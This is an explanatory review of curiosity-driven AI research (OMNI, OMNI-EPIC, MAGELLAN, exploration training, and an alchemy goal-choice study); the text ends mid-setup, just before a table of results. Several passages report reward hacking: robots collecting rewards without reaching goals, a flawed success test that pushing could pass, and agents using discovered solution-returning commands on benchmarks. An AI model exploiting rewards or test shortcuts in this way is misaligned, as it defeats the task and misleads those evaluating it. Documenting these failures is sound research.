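OMNI regularly tests the agent on every task in a fixed list and records its success rate. It first corrects for luck. If the agent succeeds in a share t of its attempts and an agent acting at random succeeds in a share t₀, the corrected rate is:

p = (t − t₀) / (1 − t₀)

An agent that succeeds 70% of the time at a task where random actions succeed 40% of the time gets a corrected rate of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues added this correction to an existing method, and their agents learned more tasks with it.

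Next come two running averages. After each test, the recent average moves a tenth of the way towards the new corrected rate, and the gradual average moves a tenth of the way towards the recent one. While the agent improves, the gradual average lags behind, and the gap between the two shows how fast the success rate is changing. Before measuring the gap, OMNI passes both averages through a function that stretches differences between low success rates:

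f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

Learning progress is the absolute difference between f(recent) and f(gradual). An improvement from 10% to 20% counts about 13 times as much as one from 80% to 90%. The stretching also makes the measure react sooner. Suppose an agent that has always failed at a task suddenly masters it and succeeds every time from then on:

| Tests since the change | Recent average | Gradual average | Plain difference | Learning progress |
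|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.003 |

Of these three moments, the plain difference is largest after ten tests, when the agent no longer needs the practice, while the stretched difference is largest straight away. OMNI converts these scores into sampling weights, which determine how often the agent practises each task.

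OMNI then uses a language model to sort the tasks into an interesting set and a boring set. The task with the highest success rate, such as "collect wood", goes into the interesting set automatically. Next, OMNI prompts the model to pick out which of the remaining tasks are boring for a player who can already collect wood. The model might pick out "collect 2 wood" and all the larger quantities, which go into the boring set. The remaining task with the highest success rate, perhaps "place table", joins the interesting set, and OMNI prompts the model again, until every task is in one set or the other. Finally, OMNI multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001 and divides all the weights by their total.

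Here is an example with three tasks and invented weights:

| Task | Weight from learning progress | Model's verdict | Weight after the verdict | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 0.2 | Interesting | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Collect 7 wood | 0.5 | Boring | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Make stone pickaxe | 0.3 | Interesting | 0.3 | 0.60 |

Without the model, the agent would spend half its time collecting seven pieces of wood.

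The language model only judges whether each task is interesting, so it cannot rank one interesting task above another. The pickaxe gets more practice than the wood because the agent is improving faster at it. OMNI therefore uses the model only to rule tasks out, which is a much smaller job than deciding which task is most worth doing.

### Results in Crafter and BabyAI

For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues used Crafter, the small survival game from the ELLM experiments, and removed the need to eat, drink and fight. Fifteen of the game's 22 tasks have nothing to do with survival, and these became the interesting ones. The researchers added 90 boring tasks, all of them repeats such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 "extremely challenging" tasks that the agent always fails by definition. The judge was GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. They ran each method ten times and counted a task as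 learned if the agent succeeded at it at least 20% of the time. The figures are medians:

| How the agent picks tasks | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 | All tasks learned | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks equally often | 3 | 4 | 10% |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 | 52% |
| By learning progress and the model's verdict (OMNI) | 14 | 82 | 78% |

The first row is a weak baseline, because an agent that picks tasks at random spends about 91% of its attempts on impossible ones. The other two rows are a better test of the model's verdict, and they show that it clearly helps. OMNI's agent even learned more of the boring tasks than the agent without the verdict, roughly 68 against 46, although it hardly ever practised them. This is presumably because an agent that is good at finding wood can also collect seven pieces when asked. OMNI also did better in the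 unmodified game, which includes hunger and monsters, in a shorter experiment with three runs per method.

BabyAI is a grid of four small rooms with keys, balls, boxes and doors. The four basic instructions are to go to an object, pick one up, open a door and put one object next to another. A task is a sequence of one to five of these instructions, which makes 1,364 possible tasks. With GPT-4 judging which tasks were interesting, OMNI's agent learned eight tasks. An agent whose training tasks were chosen by learning progress alone learned four, and an agent with randomly chosen tasks learned one. Their average success rates over all the tasks were below 1% (0.75%, 0.59% and 0.47%, respectively), though the differences are statistically significant.

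To test the model's judgments, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with an oracle, a hand-written rule that labels tasks correctly by their own definition. In Crafter, the rule keeps the 15 interesting tasks and gives all others a weight of 0.001. In BabyAI, it keeps only the tasks with a single instruction. Agents did about equally well with either, and only one of the comparisons was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that language models can capture key aspects of what people typically find interesting.

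### Spotting repeats

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the researchers wrote the oracle themselves rather than asking people which tasks they found interesting. Among the tasks an agent can learn in Crafter, the oracle's rule amounts to keeping those without a number in the name, which a programmer could write in one line of code.

GPT-3's prompt also included three worked examples of the same rule, that a different quantity of the same thing is boring. In one, the player can already collect wood, so collecting two or three pieces is labeled "False", meaning boring, while a wood pickaxe is labeled "True". The other two use iron pickaxes and placing stones. The main experiment therefore tested whether GPT-3 could apply this rule to other things in the same game. The sample reasoning in the BabyAI prompt likewise states directly that recombinations of tasks the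 agent can already do are not interesting.

Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with a program that turns each task's name into a vector and treats tasks with similar vectors as the same kind of thing. The program did as well as GPT-3 on the repeats, which helps show how much understanding the job takes.

The program fell behind when the researchers added 105 compound tasks, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe", each combining two of the 15 interesting tasks. It tended to treat a long, unusual name as something new, whereas GPT-3 could take into account that a player who can do both halves has little left to learn. OMNI and the oracle each learned 11 interesting tasks in this setting, compared with nine for learning progress alone. GPT-3 was therefore doing more than comparing words, although the compound tasks were still redundant ones.

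OMNI's experiments support the claim that a language model can recognise when a task adds little to what the agent already knows. Avoiding redundancy is only part of what people mean by interesting. Almost anyone would agree that collecting a seventh piece of wood is dull, but people disagree more about whether to build a furnace or a sword next, and OMNI never has the model make that choice. Later studies tested the broader claim, that a model can judge what people find interesting, against people's actual choices, using an alchemy game, pastimes and mathematics problems.

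Using the oracle is defensible because Zhang and colleagues needed an answer key to check the model's judgments against. They acknowledge that nobody could write one for a complex world, which is why they want a model to do the judging. But this means the model's judgments are easiest to check in worlds simple enough that the model isn't needed.

### When "boring" is the wrong answer

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues added synonymous tasks such as "gather wood" and "harvest wood", which have exactly the same condition for success as "collect wood". GPT-3 marked them as boring, as most people would.

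That was a mistake for this agent because it had no prior knowledge of language. "Gather" and "collect" were unrelated symbols to it, and it had to learn from scratch that the two tasks were the same. The paper's main text lists synonyms among the boring tasks, but the oracle in the appendix counts synonyms of interesting tasks as interesting. The agent learned 389 tasks with the oracle's judgments, 307 with GPT-3's, and 302 with learning progress alone, so GPT-3 added almost nothing by this measure.

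The researchers then changed the prompt to explain that the agent doesn't know any language and perceives synonyms as completely different tasks. GPT-3 now marked "gather wood" as interesting, and the agent learned 393 tasks. In early trials, GPT-3 and GPT-4 could also infer this from differences in the agent's success rates between synonyms.

The paper presents this as evidence that OMNI adapts when it has enough information, which is fair. The result also shows that the oracle doesn't measure human interest. Its labels followed what this agent still had to learn, whereas a person who has collected wood has no reason to be curious about gathering it. OMNI matched the oracle once the prompt steered GPT-3 away from the answer a person would ordinarily give.

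*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) objects more generally that what brings progress for a person need not bring it for an artificial learner, while OMNI in effect picks tasks a person would want to learn next. The essay accepts that the method works in practice. It questions whether current language models have a notion of interest that holds for every kind of mind, and suggests that an agent exploring without human guidance would need to find promising areas that human intuition hasn't reached. The synonyms are a small example of the mismatch between people and artificial learners. An agent with a better grasp of language wouldn't have this problem, but other differences would remain. For example, a robot may need hours of practice at things that bore any adult, such as walking through a doorway.

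### A kitchen with unlimited tasks

An agent can exhaust a fixed list of tasks, so Zhang and colleagues also built a version in which the language model writes the tasks. They tested it in AI2-THOR, a realistic 3D kitchen where the agent sees through a camera and has 13 actions, such as moving ahead, picking up an object and slicing it.

GPT-4 is given the tasks the agent does well and those it can't do yet, and proposes three new ones that are learnable and interesting. It also writes each task as a series of conditions that a program can check. In one example, the agent can find an apple, a knife and a potato but can't yet pick up the apple or open the fridge. GPT-4 proposes slicing the potato with the knife, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine. For the slicing task, the program checks that the potato is in view, then that the knife is in view, and then that the potato is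 sliced, but it doesn't check that the agent used the knife.

Over ten runs, the agent learned a median of 13 tasks, with a task now counted as learned if the agent succeeded more than 60% of the time. It learned two with learning progress and randomly generated tasks, and none with random tasks alone.

The comparison has little to do with interest, though. A program generated the random tasks by combining up to ten conditions, so most were far too hard. GPT-4 translated these tasks into English for the agent, and some of the translations were wrong. In one printed example, the program checks for a knife in the pot, but the English version asks for a spatula in the pot and a knife in the microwave. GPT-4's own proposals did better at least partly because they were short and achievable. To isolate the effect of interest, the researchers would have needed to include a GPT-4 asked only for learnable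 tasks, not interesting ones. The next version of the system included this comparison.

### OMNI-EPIC: writing the world as well as the task

In the kitchen, GPT-4 could invent tasks but could only use the objects already there. In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), a team that again included Zhang and Clune, had a language model write the code for the environment too. EPIC stands for Environments Programmed in Code. The learner is a simulated R2D2, the robot from *Star Wars*, which can roll forwards and backwards, turn left and right, jump, or do nothing.

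The system keeps an archive of every task it has tried, starting from three that people wrote, and repeats the following cycle:

1. A program picks a task from the archive at random and finds the most similar ones, up to five that the robot learned and five that it failed.
2. Claude 3 Opus, a model from Anthropic, reads these and describes a new task in words.
3. The same model writes code for the task's world, its reward function and a separate test for success. If the code crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to five times.
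4. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compares the new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and decides whether it is interesting. If it isn't, the system discards it.
5. The robot trains on the task for about an hour, starting from the skills it learned on the most similar task it has mastered.
6. If the robot passes the test, the task joins the archive as a success. If it fails, the model revises the world or the reward and the robot tries again, and a second failure goes into the archive as well.

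Step 4 adds a second judgement because Claude sees only a small part of the archive when it writes a task and may unknowingly repeat an old one. Faldor and colleagues compare this to a researcher who has an idea after reading a few papers and then checks the literature before publishing. They also expect models to be better at judging a task than at inventing one.

A robot can often collect rewards without reaching the goal, because the reward function has to lead it there in small steps, for instance by rewarding speed. The separate test for success guards against this. It plays no part in training, so the robot doesn't learn to exploit it.

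In one run, the robot learned to cross a bridge with moving segments. Claude combined that task with one of the starting tasks to make a bridge with both gaps and moving segments, which the robot also learned to cross. When the robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later tasks with platforms did not include pushing. After the robot failed on an obstacle course, Claude wrote one with fewer obstacles.

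### Where the tests fall short

To show how varied the tasks could get, Faldor and colleagues had the system generate 200 tasks without training a robot, assuming that every task would be learned. One task is to clean up a construction site by sorting bricks, metal and wood into three bins while avoiding a bulldozer. In the printed code, the bins are solid blocks that can't hold anything, and a brick counts as "placed" once the robot has touched the brick and the brick has touched the right block. A robot could pass by pushing everything against the right blocks and returning to its starting point. The task also requires the robot to pick things up, which the task generator's prompt rules out because this robot can't.

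For the runs with training, 50 people watched videos of the robot and judged whether it had completed its task. Their answers matched the program's result 72.7% of the time. That isn't high for a yes-or-no question, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the program marked as successful. If it marked 70% of them as successful, a person who answered "yes" to every video would have matched it 70% of the time. The paper includes no other human ratings, so it has none of whether the tasks were interesting.

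### What the ablations show

Faldor and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time. In the run they describe in most detail, the full system proposed 23 tasks. The robot learned 16 and failed six, and GPT-4o rejected one as uninteresting. They compared this with single runs of three reduced versions:

| Version | Tasks learned |
|---|---|
| Full system | 16 |
| Claude sees random tasks from the archive instead of similar ones | 5 |
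| Claude sees no failed tasks | 7 |
| The prompt doesn't ask for learnable tasks | 0 |

Each version was run only once, so the exact numbers mean little. In the last row, Claude was still told to propose interesting tasks, but the robot couldn't learn any of them. Unlike the others, that version's prompt also asked for "rich environments with a large number of diverse objects and terrains", which probably made the tasks even harder. The result still suggests that asking for interesting tasks doesn't help a learner without some control over difficulty.

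The robot also learned more tasks when it started each one from an earlier skill. Over five runs of 25 tasks, it learned a median of 63% this way, compared with 37% when it started from scratch.

OMNI-EPIC includes the comparison that the kitchen experiment lacked, between the full system and a version that doesn't consider interest. In that version, the prompt no longer asks for interesting tasks, and the system skips GPT-4o's judgement. To measure variety, the researchers turned each task's description and code into a vector, reduced the vectors to points on a flat map, divided the map into squares and counted the squares that contained a task. In the long runs without training, the full system filled more squares than the version without interest or a version without the archive. OMNI-EPIC reports the difference as statistically significant, but each version had only three runs, too few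 for an exact form of the test to give a p-value below the usual 0.05. In the shorter runs with training, the difference wasn't always significant.

The second measure counts tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard, that the robot eventually learns, and that a language model considers interesting. The full system scored higher on this over five runs. That result is partly circular, since a system that uses a language model to filter its tasks should do well on a score that also uses one to judge them. But the full system also scored higher on an older version of the measure that leaves out interest, which is better evidence. Asking for interesting tasks seems to have given the robot more things it could learn. Faldor and colleagues also report that the score kept rising for as long as they could run the system, though it would be surprising if it had levelled off in runs of around 25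 tasks.

### Whose idea of interesting?

OMNI is based on the idea that interest is too hard to define, so it is odd that the prompts define it in such detail. In OMNI-EPIC, GPT-4o can accept a task if it is novel, creative or surprising, "fun or engaging to watch", useful according to humans, or not too easy for the robot. Any one of these is enough. Few working tasks seem likely to fail all of them, which may be why GPT-4o turned down only one in 23.

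The prompt also lets Claude take inspiration from real-world tasks or video games. Many of the results look like video games, with lava to jump over, logs that roll towards the robot and a drawbridge that comes down at the push of a button. Faldor and colleagues see signs of creativity because the system invented moving platforms, buttons and levers, although the three starting tasks had no moving objects. But the prompt also has a place for example environments, and one of the examples in the appendix is a boat that crosses lava when the robot presses a button, so Claude had probably been given examples of moving objects and buttons before it proposed any.

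The OMNI-EPIC paper can't rule out that the system reproduces worlds from its training text, though an online search didn't find the same ones. The paper argues, correctly, that copies would still be useful for training. But copying would weaken the hope that the model's judgment of what is interesting extends to things people have never thought of, and the paper leaves that question to future work.

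Zhang and colleagues also expected that, by Goodhart's law, any model of what is interesting would show its faults once another system was trained to satisfy it. Neither version of OMNI trains a system this way. The model that writes the tasks doesn't learn from the judge's verdicts, so it can't find out which descriptions get a worthless task accepted.

### Judging research ideas

Automated research systems have taken up the same method. In the AI Scientist, which Lu and colleagues described in 2024 and published in *Nature* in 2026, a language model judges its own research ideas. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) groups this work with OMNI and OMNI-EPIC, and objects that such agents take their notion of interest from a model "without comparing it against what people actually select". That comparison matters more in research than in Crafter, because nobody can list the ideas worth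 pursuing, so there is no oracle to check the model against. OMNI's skill at spotting repetitive tasks is also a less reliable guide in research. Collecting a seventh piece of wood teaches an agent almost nothing, but repeating an old experiment with a larger sample can be the most useful thing a researcher does, and a model that is good at spotting repeats might well reject it.

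## MAGELLAN: choosing among worded goals by predicted learning

OMNI measured learning progress by testing its agent on every task in a list, then had a language model rule out the boring ones. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) also uses learning progress, but has no language model judging which tasks are interesting. Its agent practises the goals on which its success rate seems to be changing, and uses its own language model to predict which goals those are.

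### Why goal-by-goal measurement fails

In the main experiment, the agent had 25,000 goals. Testing it once on each goal would take 25,000 attempts, and one attempt is too few to estimate a success rate well. The program would also have to repeat the whole test regularly to detect changes in these rates. Repeated testing was practical for OMNI because it had only 1,128 tasks.

Counting successes only on the goals that the agent practises takes less computation. But the agent made 500,000 attempts, which is only 20 per goal if it spreads them evenly. This method also misses skills that carry over from one goal to another. An agent that has learned to grow carrots can probably grow tomatoes, but if it has never tried tomatoes, its record for them is empty.

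Researchers have usually dealt with this by sorting goals into groups by hand and measuring progress for each group. That takes expert knowledge, and it assumes that goals in a group are about equally hard and that practice in one group doesn't help with another.

### Predicting success from the sentence

The agent is Flan-T5, a small language model with 248 million parameters, which learns by trial and error to pick actions. A second version of the same model learns to predict whether the agent will succeed. It reads the goal and the scene, such as "Grow lion" with water, a carrot seed, a baby lion and a baby cow in view, and encodes them as a vector. A small network converts the vector into a probability of success, C(g).

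After each attempt, the program records the outcome r, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It trains the predictor on recent outcomes to minimize:

−[r ln C(g) + (1 − r) ln(1 − C(g))]

If the predictor gives an 80% chance of success, this penalty is 0.22 when the agent succeeds and 1.61 when it fails. Training changes the vectors as well as the final network, so an attempt at one goal also changes the predictions for goals with similar vectors.

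The program saves old copies of the predictor and gives the same goal to the oldest and the newest. The estimated learning progress is the absolute difference between their answers:

LP(g) = |C_now(g) − C_past(g)|

Neither copy needs a record of attempts at that particular goal. Suppose the agent has been practising growing carrots and has never tried the other two goals in this table (the figures are invented):

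| Goal | Past prediction | Present prediction | Learning progress | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow carrot | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 50% |
| Grow tomato | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 40% |
| Grow cow | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 10% |

If the program only counted past attempts, tomatoes and cows would both score zero. The agent chooses some goals at random and the rest in proportion to their learning progress. All its choices are random at first, and the random share gradually falls to a fifth.

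### The goals in Little-Zoo

Gaven and colleagues built Little-Zoo, a text-only world based on IMAGINE's Playground. It contains furniture, plants, plant-eating animals, meat-eating animals and water. To grow a lion, the agent has to water a seed, feed the grown plant to a baby cow or another plant-eater, and then feed the grown animal to a baby lion.

A goal consists of an instruction and a scene with four things in it. There are about 20 million combinations, most of them impossible. Some are obviously impossible, such as growing a desk. Others take more knowledge of the world to spot, such as growing a coyote when there is water and a baby cow but no seed. The 25,000 training goals had this mix:

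| Kind of goal | Fewest actions needed | Share of goals |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | – | 80% |
| Grasp something | 2 | 16% |
| Grow a plant | 4 | 3.2% |
| Grow a plant-eater | 7 | 0.7% |
| Grow a meat-eater | 10 | 0.1% |

An agent that picks goals at random therefore wastes about 400,000 of its 500,000 attempts, and makes only around 600 at growing meat-eaters.

### Mastery and new goals

Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with random choice and with two other ways of estimating progress. One counted successes on each practised goal. The other counted successes within five groups that the researchers had defined, one for each of the four kinds of possible goal and one for all impossible goals.

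Over eight runs, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups that reached a success rate of at least 90% on all four kinds of possible goal. Agents that measured progress separately for each goal never mastered growing meat-eaters. Agents with expert groups learned faster than MAGELLAN, largely because an agent that picks a group first and chooses at random will try to grow a meat-eater one time in five, compared with about one time in 800 when it picks from the whole list.

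The next table shows how far each method's predictions were from the agent's actual success rate on goals it had never seen, averaged over training:

| Unseen goal | MAGELLAN | Expert groups | Goal by goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp something | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| Grow a plant-eater | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Grow a meat-eater | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.00 |

The goal-by-goal method assumes zero success for any goal without a record. It gets a perfect score in the last row only because its agents never learned to grow meat-eaters.

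To test adaptation, Gaven and colleagues replaced every goal with an unseen one at ten different points in one MAGELLAN run, and from each point continued training with each method for 50,000 attempts. When the agent was in the middle of learning to grow meat-eaters, MAGELLAN continued with the new versions of those goals and did as well as the expert groups. When the agent wasn't making progress on anything, MAGELLAN had no advantage, since it had no progress to carry over. Late in training, agents using random choice or goal-by-goal measurement lost some of their skill after the switch and didn't recover it.

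These new goals, though, only recombined the same kinds of instruction and the same 25 things, so an unseen goal could be growing a lion next to a different piece of furniture. The experiment shows that the predictor can predict success at a known task in a new scene, which is easier than predicting success at a new kind of task.

### What people supplied

The designers wrote every goal and the program that checked whether the agent had reached it. MAGELLAN is therefore autotelic only in the weaker sense that it selects its goals. In the full set of 20 million goals, 92% are impossible. The designers reduced this share to 80% because an agent choosing at random would otherwise have taken too long to find anything learnable.

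*HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) also starts from existing goals and reward functions, but uses predicted success differently. A language model breaks a hard goal into smaller ones, and can choose only those that a second, faster policy is likely to achieve.

Flan-T5 learned from human writing that a carrot resembles a tomato, and this also affects which goals the predictor treats as similar. But when Gaven and colleagues kept the model's original vectors and trained only the small network on top, the agent never got past growing plants. A map of the vectors showed no clear grouping before training. Afterwards, the possible goals were grouped by kind, and many of the impossible ones by what was missing, such as water. Much of the useful similarity therefore came from the agent's own successes and failures. Replacing "carrot" and "lion" with invented words would show how much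 the human writing had contributed.

### When the predictor goes wrong

The predictor will be wrong when two goals are worded similarly but must be achieved differently. Suppose carrots grow with water but tomatoes need milk. As the agent gets better at growing carrots, its predicted success with tomatoes rises too. The agent mistakes this rise for progress and wastes some practice on tomatoes, until its failures correct the prediction.

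A mistake that stays the same is harder to correct. If the old and new predictors both predict 0% success on a learnable goal, its estimated progress is zero, and the agent will try it only by chance. Something like this may have happened when the policy and the predictor shared trained weights. The predictor classed growing meat-eaters as impossible, and the agent never mastered it. A constant overestimate does less harm when the agent is improving at a goal, because subtracting the old prediction from the new one cancels it out. MAGELLAN could therefore choose meat-eaters sensibly even though it overestimated the agent's success at growing them.

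Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, tested a similar predictor on multiple-choice questions by training ten language models to predict their own accuracy before answering. On questions close to the training data, the predictions followed true accuracy. On questions further from it, they followed consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured one answer, right or wrong. One model trained on medical questions was tested on medical topics it hadn't trained on. Its predictions correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy, and it was badly overconfident on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer.

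An agent that always brings water to a baby lion is also consistently wrong. If its predictor treats consistency as skill, it may class growing lions as already mastered and predict no further progress. MAGELLAN has some protection because it keeps learning from new attempts, whereas Yax and colleagues tested their models after training had ended. But new attempts can correct the error only if the agent tries that goal or one that the predictor treats as similar.

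### The case for investigating

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that today's language-model agents don't explore out of curiosity. A model in use is a fixed rule for predicting the next word. Adding randomness or generating more candidates makes the output more varied but doesn't improve the agent's model of the world. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 that a program should earn rewards for improving its predictions, and he and his co-authors on this paper want language-model agents to return to that idea.

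Their example is an agent studying a new material. An agent that only samples generates many hypotheses, tests them in any order and records the failures. A curious agent predicts what each experiment would show under each hypothesis, runs the most informative experiment, and uses the result to choose the next.

They cite Engländer (2026), *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, as evidence that interacting with the world isn't enough. In over 90% of attempts at AppWorld, a set of test tasks, agents saw documentation for a command that returns the complete solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7%. This may partly be because models trained not to cheat avoid such commands. On another set of tasks, Terminal-Bench, agents found a solution in about 80% of runs and used it in 37% to 50%.

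Amayuelas and colleagues set four requirements for a curious agent, and a fifth for one that works without a given problem. They don't discuss MAGELLAN, which meets some of these better than others:

| Requirement | MAGELLAN |
|---|---|
| Predict how the environment responds to the agent's actions | Partly: it predicts only success or failure |
| Improve the predictions during an episode | Only between attempts |
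| Act in order to learn | When choosing goals, but not when choosing individual actions |
| Keep the improvement once the text is out of the model's context | Yes, in its weights |
| Choose what to investigate | Only from the designers' list |

The second verdict depends on what counts as an episode. An attempt in Little-Zoo lasts at most 15 actions, and the predictor keeps learning throughout the run, while the agent is choosing goals. So this training avoids the objection Amayuelas and colleagues make to ordinary training, which is that it finishes before the agent starts being used.

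A deeper difference is that MAGELLAN favours goals on which the agent's skill is improving, while they favour improving predictions. An agent may know exactly how to grow a lion and still need practice at the ten steps. MAGELLAN would lead it to practise, but seeking better predictions alone would give it little reason to.

They also argue that a notion of interest fixed in advance is not enough. Their example is SENSEI, the robot system whose standard for an interesting image comes from GPT-4's earlier judgements. They want an open-ended agent to choose for itself what to investigate. MAGELLAN supports part of their case, because the learning it predicts for a goal drops to zero once the agent has mastered it, without anyone having to label the goal boring.

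The best reply is OMNI's point that a goal can be learnable without being worth learning. Little-Zoo has many impossible goals, but it doesn't have an endless supply of trivial goals that the agent can learn. Crafter did, and there OMNI's agent learned more of the interesting tasks with a judge than with learning progress alone. Zhang and colleagues measured progress by testing the agent directly, so a better predictor would probably not have closed that gap. A fixed judge can also take the learner into account, since OMNI's prompt included what the agent could already do.

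Learning progress can also be hard to estimate. WorldLLM, which Amayuelas and colleagues say meets their first four requirements, is an agent that revises written hypotheses about its environment. It did best when it looked for large prediction errors, and worse when it looked for learning progress.

### Training agents to look around first

An agent can also explore without a goal. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) let agents explore three text worlds (a household, a science simulation and a crafting game) for up to 100 steps before giving them a task. After exploring, each agent wrote a summary of what it had found, which went into the prompt for the task.

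To score the exploration, a program reads the game's internal record and lists checkpoints: places, objects and actions that work, such as opening a drawer. The score is the share of these that the agent discovers:

coverage = checkpoints found / all checkpoints

If a bedroom has 20 checkpoints and the agent finds the bed, picks up a book and opens one drawer, it scores 15%. Ye and colleagues also gave each agent's summary to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, to see whether it helped with tasks. The results are averages over the three worlds:

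| Explorer | Coverage | Change in Qwen3-4B's task success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B after training on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 points |

Having a poor summary was worse than having no summary. Training on tasks also made the small model explore less. In one bedroom, a model trained only on tasks stopped after one step and wrote a general description of what households contain.

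Ye and colleagues then rewarded exploration directly. For each situation, the model makes eight attempts, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. They used five task attempts, scored on success, for every exploration attempt, scored on coverage. In the same bedroom, a model trained this way explored for 49 steps, reached 87% coverage and learned that it could carry only one object at a time.

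Without looking around first, Qwen3-4B averaged 73.9% task success after training on tasks alone and 77.2% after mixed training. Looking around first raised the mixed-trained model's success to 79.5% and slightly lowered that of the model trained only on tasks. More than half of the total gain, from 73.9% to 79.5%, therefore came from the mixed training itself. One likely reason is that models trained to explore get stuck less. In failed household tasks, they repeated actions 25% of the time, compared with 63% for models trained only on tasks.

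This still isn't curiosity by the standard of Amayuelas and colleagues, because the agent doesn't make explicit predictions or choose actions by how much they would improve those predictions. The designers also decide what counts as a discovery, since their program builds the list of checkpoints and filters it for relevance. During training, an agent would get no reward for finding something that isn't on the list.

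## An alchemy game: which goals people and models choose

OMNI relies on the assumption that training on human writing gives language models a sense of what people find worth doing. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested part of that assumption. They had language models play a game that people had already played, and compared the goals the models and people chose.

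### The game

The player is an apprentice alchemist. On each trial, the player picks one of six potions to make, then adds ingredients to a cauldron one at a time. A flask fills if the ingredients are right and in the right order, and otherwise stays empty. Each potion has one fixed recipe. The player isn't told the recipe, but knows how many ingredients it needs and which four are available for it. Four of the potions need two ingredients, which allows 4 × 3 = 12 possible sequences. The other two need all four, which allows 24.

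Some recipes are connected. Suppose the red potion takes a frog and then mushrooms, and the yellow one takes a horseshoe and then a butterfly. One of the four-ingredient potions then follows the red recipe with the yellow one, taking the frog, mushrooms, horseshoe and butterfly in that order. Another potion uses the finished potions as ingredients, red and then yellow. A player who notices these connections can skip most of the search. The other two potions aren't connected to anything else on the list.

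The game starts with 12 practice trials on assigned potions, followed by 144 trials in which the player freely chooses which potion to make. A surprise test follows, in which the player has to make each of the six potions four times without feedback. The test also includes two new potions, whose recipes are the two halves of the unconnected four-ingredient recipe. The test is needed because a player who made the same potion 144 times would otherwise appear to be an excellent learner.

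### How people choose

The human data come from *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, 2024), which analysed the choices of 175 students at the University of California, Berkeley. The students got course credit for taking part but nothing extra for making potions, and nobody told them to learn the recipes.

Ordinary learning progress, the signal behind OMNI and MAGELLAN, has a gap that this game exposes. Someone trying every combination on a lock has a success rate of zero until it opens, so their measured progress is zero too, yet each failure leaves fewer combinations to try. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues call this hidden progress latent learning progress. For a potion that the player hasn't made yet, they calculate:

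LLP = 1 − (sequences tried / possible sequences)

Despite its name, LLP is the share of the search that remains. It falls as the player gets closer to the answer and drops to 0 once the player makes the potion.

They then fitted several models of how the students chose. In the most successful one, the value of a potion g depends on the player's recent success with it and on its LLP, and the values determine the probability of choosing each potion:

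V(g) = β₁ · success(g) + β₂ · LLP(g)

P(g) = exp V(g) / Σ exp V(h), with the sum running over all the potions h

Both weights came out negative on average. The students tended to leave potions they could already make, and among the rest they preferred those they were close to solving. Here is an invented choice among three two-ingredient potions, with weights of −4 and −3, which are near the students' averages:

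| Potion | Success | LLP | Value | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already solved | 1 | 0 | −4 | 3% |
| Unsolved, 9 of 12 sequences tried | 0 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 79% |
| Unsolved, 3 of 12 sequences tried | 0 | 0.75 | −2.25 | 18% |

Ordinary learning progress can't tell the two unsolved potions apart, because the player has never succeeded with either.

The researchers estimated how well each model accounted for each student's choices, with the models' scores adding up to 1. The model with latent progress averaged 0.63, a version that also took the connections between recipes into account averaged 0.22, and the model with ordinary learning progress averaged 0.12. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) found in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* that people do use ordinary learning progress when choosing between activities. The two findings are compatible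 because the alchemy game was built to separate the two signals, and other activities may not separate them.

Molinaro, Colas and colleagues suggest building latent progress into artificial agents, which could then detect progress before their first success. This would be hard in most of the worlds described so far, because the formula requires the number of possible solutions. That number is 12 or 24 in the alchemy game but unknown for a goal like serving a meal in LMA3's kitchen.

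### Five models play

Molinaro, August and colleagues turned the game into text, with a record of every earlier trial in the prompt. They ran it 50 times each with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur. The first four are general-purpose models from 2025. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) made Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, on data from psychology experiments, and presented it in *Centaur* as a model of human cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) acknowledges that the model predicts people's decisions remarkably well, but raises theoretical concerns about treating it as a candidate for a unified theory of the mind.

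One of the main measures is Shannon entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of a player's 144 choices that went to potion i. It measures how evenly the player spread those choices across the potions. The Hill numbers for LMA3's goals also used Shannon entropy.

Suppose a player makes eight choices: red four times, yellow twice and green twice. The shares are ½, ¼ and ¼, and each contributes about 0.35, so the entropy is 1.04. A player who only ever makes red scores 0, and one who makes all six potions equally often scores ln 6, or about 1.79. The figures below are averages:

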